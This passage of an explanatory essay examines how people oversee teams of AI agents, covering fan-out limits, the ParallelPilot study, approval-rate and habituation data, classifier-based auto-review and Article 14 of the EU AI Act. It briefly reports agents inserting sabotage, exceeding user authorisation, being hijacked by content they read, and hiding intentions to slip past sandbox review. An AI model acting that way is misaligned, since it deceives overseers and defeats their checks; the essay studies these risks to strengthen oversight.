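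In *Fan-out*, an earlier paper on simulated search robots, Olsen and Wood replace neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. They divide it by the same interaction time but leave out the "plus one". With 20 and 5 minutes, this gives five agents if each keeps working while the person deals with it, and four if it stops to wait for a reply. When agents stop, as many do, the person has five agents, but at most four are working at any moment.

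Olsen and Wood switched to activity time because their first measurements of neglect time were too long. They had placed robots at random and timed how long each ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. Real users stepped in sooner, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it with a distant goal. A firm that times its agents on test tasks will probably overestimate their neglect time in the same way.

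When a simulated robot met a rock, it stopped, and the user could see that it had stopped. Language-model agents can keep working after an error, as the billing agents do after the price table goes wrong. The time until such an agent stops is therefore a poor measure of how long a person can safely ignore it.

### Waiting, switching and linked failures

The formula assumes that agents need help at evenly spaced moments. If running times and interaction times vary at random around the same averages of 20 and 5 minutes, agents sometimes need help together and have to queue. A standard queueing model, with exponentially distributed times and agents that stop until the person replies, gives these results:

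| Agents | Working, on average | Average wait for the person | Share of the person's time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 minutes | 55% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.2 minutes | 80% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 16.3 minutes | 97% |

Going from five agents to eight adds less than one working agent and makes each request wait more than twice as long. However many agents there are, the average number working (second column) cannot exceed four, because the person can handle only one request every 5 minutes and each answer lets an agent work for 20 minutes. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a simulation of several operators controlling robots, and found signs that operators may do better below their maximum capacity.

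Switching between agents makes each interaction longer. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recovering the context, solving the problem and giving the command. They expected choosing a robot and recovering the context to take longer as the number of robots grew. If recovering the context adds 2 minutes to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3.9.

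Linked failures break the assumption that the agents are independent. A doubtful price can stop the migration, notice and billing agents at once, and the last agent then waits 10 minutes while the person answers the other two. One answer might settle all three questions, but finding it may take more than 5 minutes because the person has to trace the price through several agents' work.

A person could have hundreds of agents running while talking only to an orchestrator, but would then depend on the orchestrator to notice which problems need a human decision.

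People can't remove the limit on how many agents they can oversee by reading faster, because agents write several times faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those rates, 20 minutes of continuous output from one agent would take more than two hours to read, so a person supervising even one agent has to choose what not to read.

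### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues studied developers who run several coding agents at once, each on its own task. They first interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft in June 2026. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time. The most sessions each user had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one user who could hand small, isolated tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. These figures are close to what the formula gives for interactions that last a few minutes.

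All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took a lot of effort. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer, and one could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not work on the same files. Another participant found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

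ParallelPilot, the tool they then built, has three parts:

- A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file.
- A logger keeps the history of each session and summarises it.
- A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or in need of an answer.

Sixteen other employees, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes each. They used ParallelPilot for one project and ordinary tools of their choice for the other. The last four rows are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

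| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and people ran about one more agent. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. With 16 participants, the study can't rule out a modest improvement there, but these results contrast sharply with the large gain in noticing.

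The dashboard showed when an agent had stopped or had a question, but people had to read the code to judge whether a busy agent was taking the right approach. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose ordinary tools. In the billing job, such a dashboard would show the migration, notice and billing agents all making good progress while they used the wrong price.

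The tool may even have discouraged a useful habit. Two participants said their usual way of switching between sessions made them reconstruct what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. Some did this less with the automatic summaries. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another reported "not thinking as hard".

The 63% gain measures speed, not quality. The researchers checked that each reported task matched a real change in the code, but participants did not have to review that code. The tool planned the work as well as displaying it, so the gain may come more from better planning than from better monitoring. Participants who felt the largest improvement in coordination tended to have the largest gains in output. This is consistent with the planning explanation, although Long and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

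### What approval rates can and cannot show

Companies that sell coding agents have better data on ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

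The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that human approval is not working as designed, although *the human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats it as an admission of this. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, described below, approves about 99% of the requests it examines. The higher rejection rate for plans also doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a routine command.

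To measure attention, researchers need requests that they already know are dangerous. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. The study also supported a product decision that Anthropic was announcing at the time.

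Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

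Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but agents left alone may also make more mistakes that need interrupting, or people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. In 17% of interruptions, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive rather than mistaken. Counting interruptions also doesn't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

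### Habituation and automation bias

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less and less to prompts that keep turning out to be harmless. Tiredness could produce a similar fall, and the study cannot separate the two. Either way, adding more prompts would probably lower the catch rate.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Rest alone does not prevent it, because it can affect an alert person on the first prompt of the day. Warnings may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

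In a team of agents, the two problems reinforce each other. By the time a dangerous request arrives, the reviewer has seen hundreds of harmless ones, and the dangerous request comes with a fluent explanation and the apparent agreement of several agents.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the damage extends beyond a single session, because people who let agents do the work get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator of a reliable system gets the least practice and then has to take over in the rare, difficult cases. Newcomers who rely on agents from the start may never acquire the skill.

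Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers will then have even less reason to look closely.

They propose supports of several kinds, some for developers to build and others for employers to organise:

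- Friction at important moments. The reviewer writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's, or names the assumption on which an approval rests.
- Fewer and better decisions. Fixed limits and automatic checks handle what does not need judgement, and related actions arrive as one batch.
- Measurement of the oversight itself. The firm plants known errors and tracks whether review times shrink as the work gets more complex.
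- Practice and rest. People regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs.
- Suitable roles. The overseer has the right expertise and does not gain from approving the work.

This is a position paper, and it does not test these supports together. Its evidence for lasting loss of skill comes partly from users' own reports and from early work on other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Comments from ParallelPilot's users fit the argument, but a 20-minute session can't show that anyone lost a skill.

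Planting errors among the items a reviewer checks is the most immediately useful proposal, because ordinary records contain too few real errors to measure the reviewer's catch rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Missing two planted errors in a row is also a reasonable cue for a break, because a reviewer who still catches 80% of them will do so only 4% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

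They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. They also argue that better explanations and logs are not enough, because people must still have the attention and knowledge to use them. The second argument is more convincing, given how little the ParallelPilot dashboard helped people verify the work.

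### Fewer prompts, or better ones

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight roles the policies give them. Requiring a human overseer can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes that a public agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Most of the underlying research concerns algorithms that advise on single decisions, but overseeing a team of agents is unlikely to be easier.

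Security practitioners tend to respond to user fatigue with narrower permissions and automatic checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a post from OpenAI, argue that frequent approval prompts can make a system less safe. Frustrated users switch off the restrictions, or allow every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and blocks its network access even when the user is tired.

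Others hold that a person must still decide on high-stakes actions. Anthropic promotes automatic review but shares this view, and it recommends that users check changes to important live systems themselves.

These positions overlap more than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, and no one cited here defends asking a person to approve every command. They disagree about whether people can do the remaining job well. Sorting actions into tiers, as described earlier, reduces the number of requests, but each firm has to test whether it improves the decisions people still make.

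### Handing routine review to another model

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A separate classifier model examines actions that could do real harm. It first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then does a slower check with reasoning on only the actions it flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

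OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of how much attention this can save. Agents took 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed permission to leave the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases, which left three questions for a person. If a careful decision takes about 33 seconds, as it did with the best interface in the November study described earlier, a person would need more than six and a half hours to handle all 720 requests, but under two minutes to handle three.

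The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study also went to the classifier, which blocked 89% of them. The published totals allow a comparison of the two kinds of reviewer on the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, whereas they would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were evidently hard for both. An inattentive person therefore adds very little to an automatic check, although an alert expert with other evidence might add much more.

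The classifier does worse on real cases in which the agent went further than the user had authorised. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 such actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

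A reviewing model can also miss an error because it has the same information as the agent. Anthropic reduces one form of this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that they can't influence its approval. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Without the agent's search results, it can't always distinguish a looked-up value from an invented one. In the billing job, it would have no invoice to compare with the figure of $240 a month.

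The orchestrator's instruction looks to a subagent like a request from the user, so anything the orchestrator asks for appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the task can still be compared with the user's own words. The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, in case the subagent was hijacked by something it read, but this second check only adds a warning.

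Shared training is harder to remove. The earlier evidence on shared wrong answers suggests that checkers built on similar models tend to miss the same errors, so a second checker adds less protection than its accuracy alone implies.

Fixed rules avoid this weakness. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested handoff checks that use no language model and compare each result with a written contract. The checks stopped real errors, such as unauthorised discounts, but 35 of their 94 halts were false alarms caused by faults in the checks. When those halts were counted as failed work, the checked system did worse than the unchecked one in four of six workflows. The first version of the paper missed this because three of its scoring programs counted any early halt as a caught error.

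In the billing job, the comparison with last year's invoices could be such a rule, and the person would handle only the exceptions.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent that hides its intentions could act inside the sandbox without review. Such an agent could also make a harmful request look innocent. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another. Under this approach, the billing agent would not be allowed to delete records unsupervised just because it had handled refunds well for a year.

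### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes some of these human abilities a design requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
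- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk list probably wouldn't cover the billing migration, but it would cover a team of agents that decides on personal loans.

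Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it allows automatic review of routine steps. But the overseers must be human, so a reviewing model cannot replace them. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Article sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, and it does not settle whether several cooperating agents count as one system or several. If they count as one, the overseer must be able to interpret what they produce together, so a status light for each agent is not enough. If they count separately, one person may have to meet all five requirements for every agent at once. The power to reverse an output is of little use for irreversible actions, which still need an approval gate.

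Overseers can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, so a provider could meet a requirement for awareness with a training course that changes nobody's decisions. A firm can learn more by planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many its overseers catch while supervising their usual number of agents.
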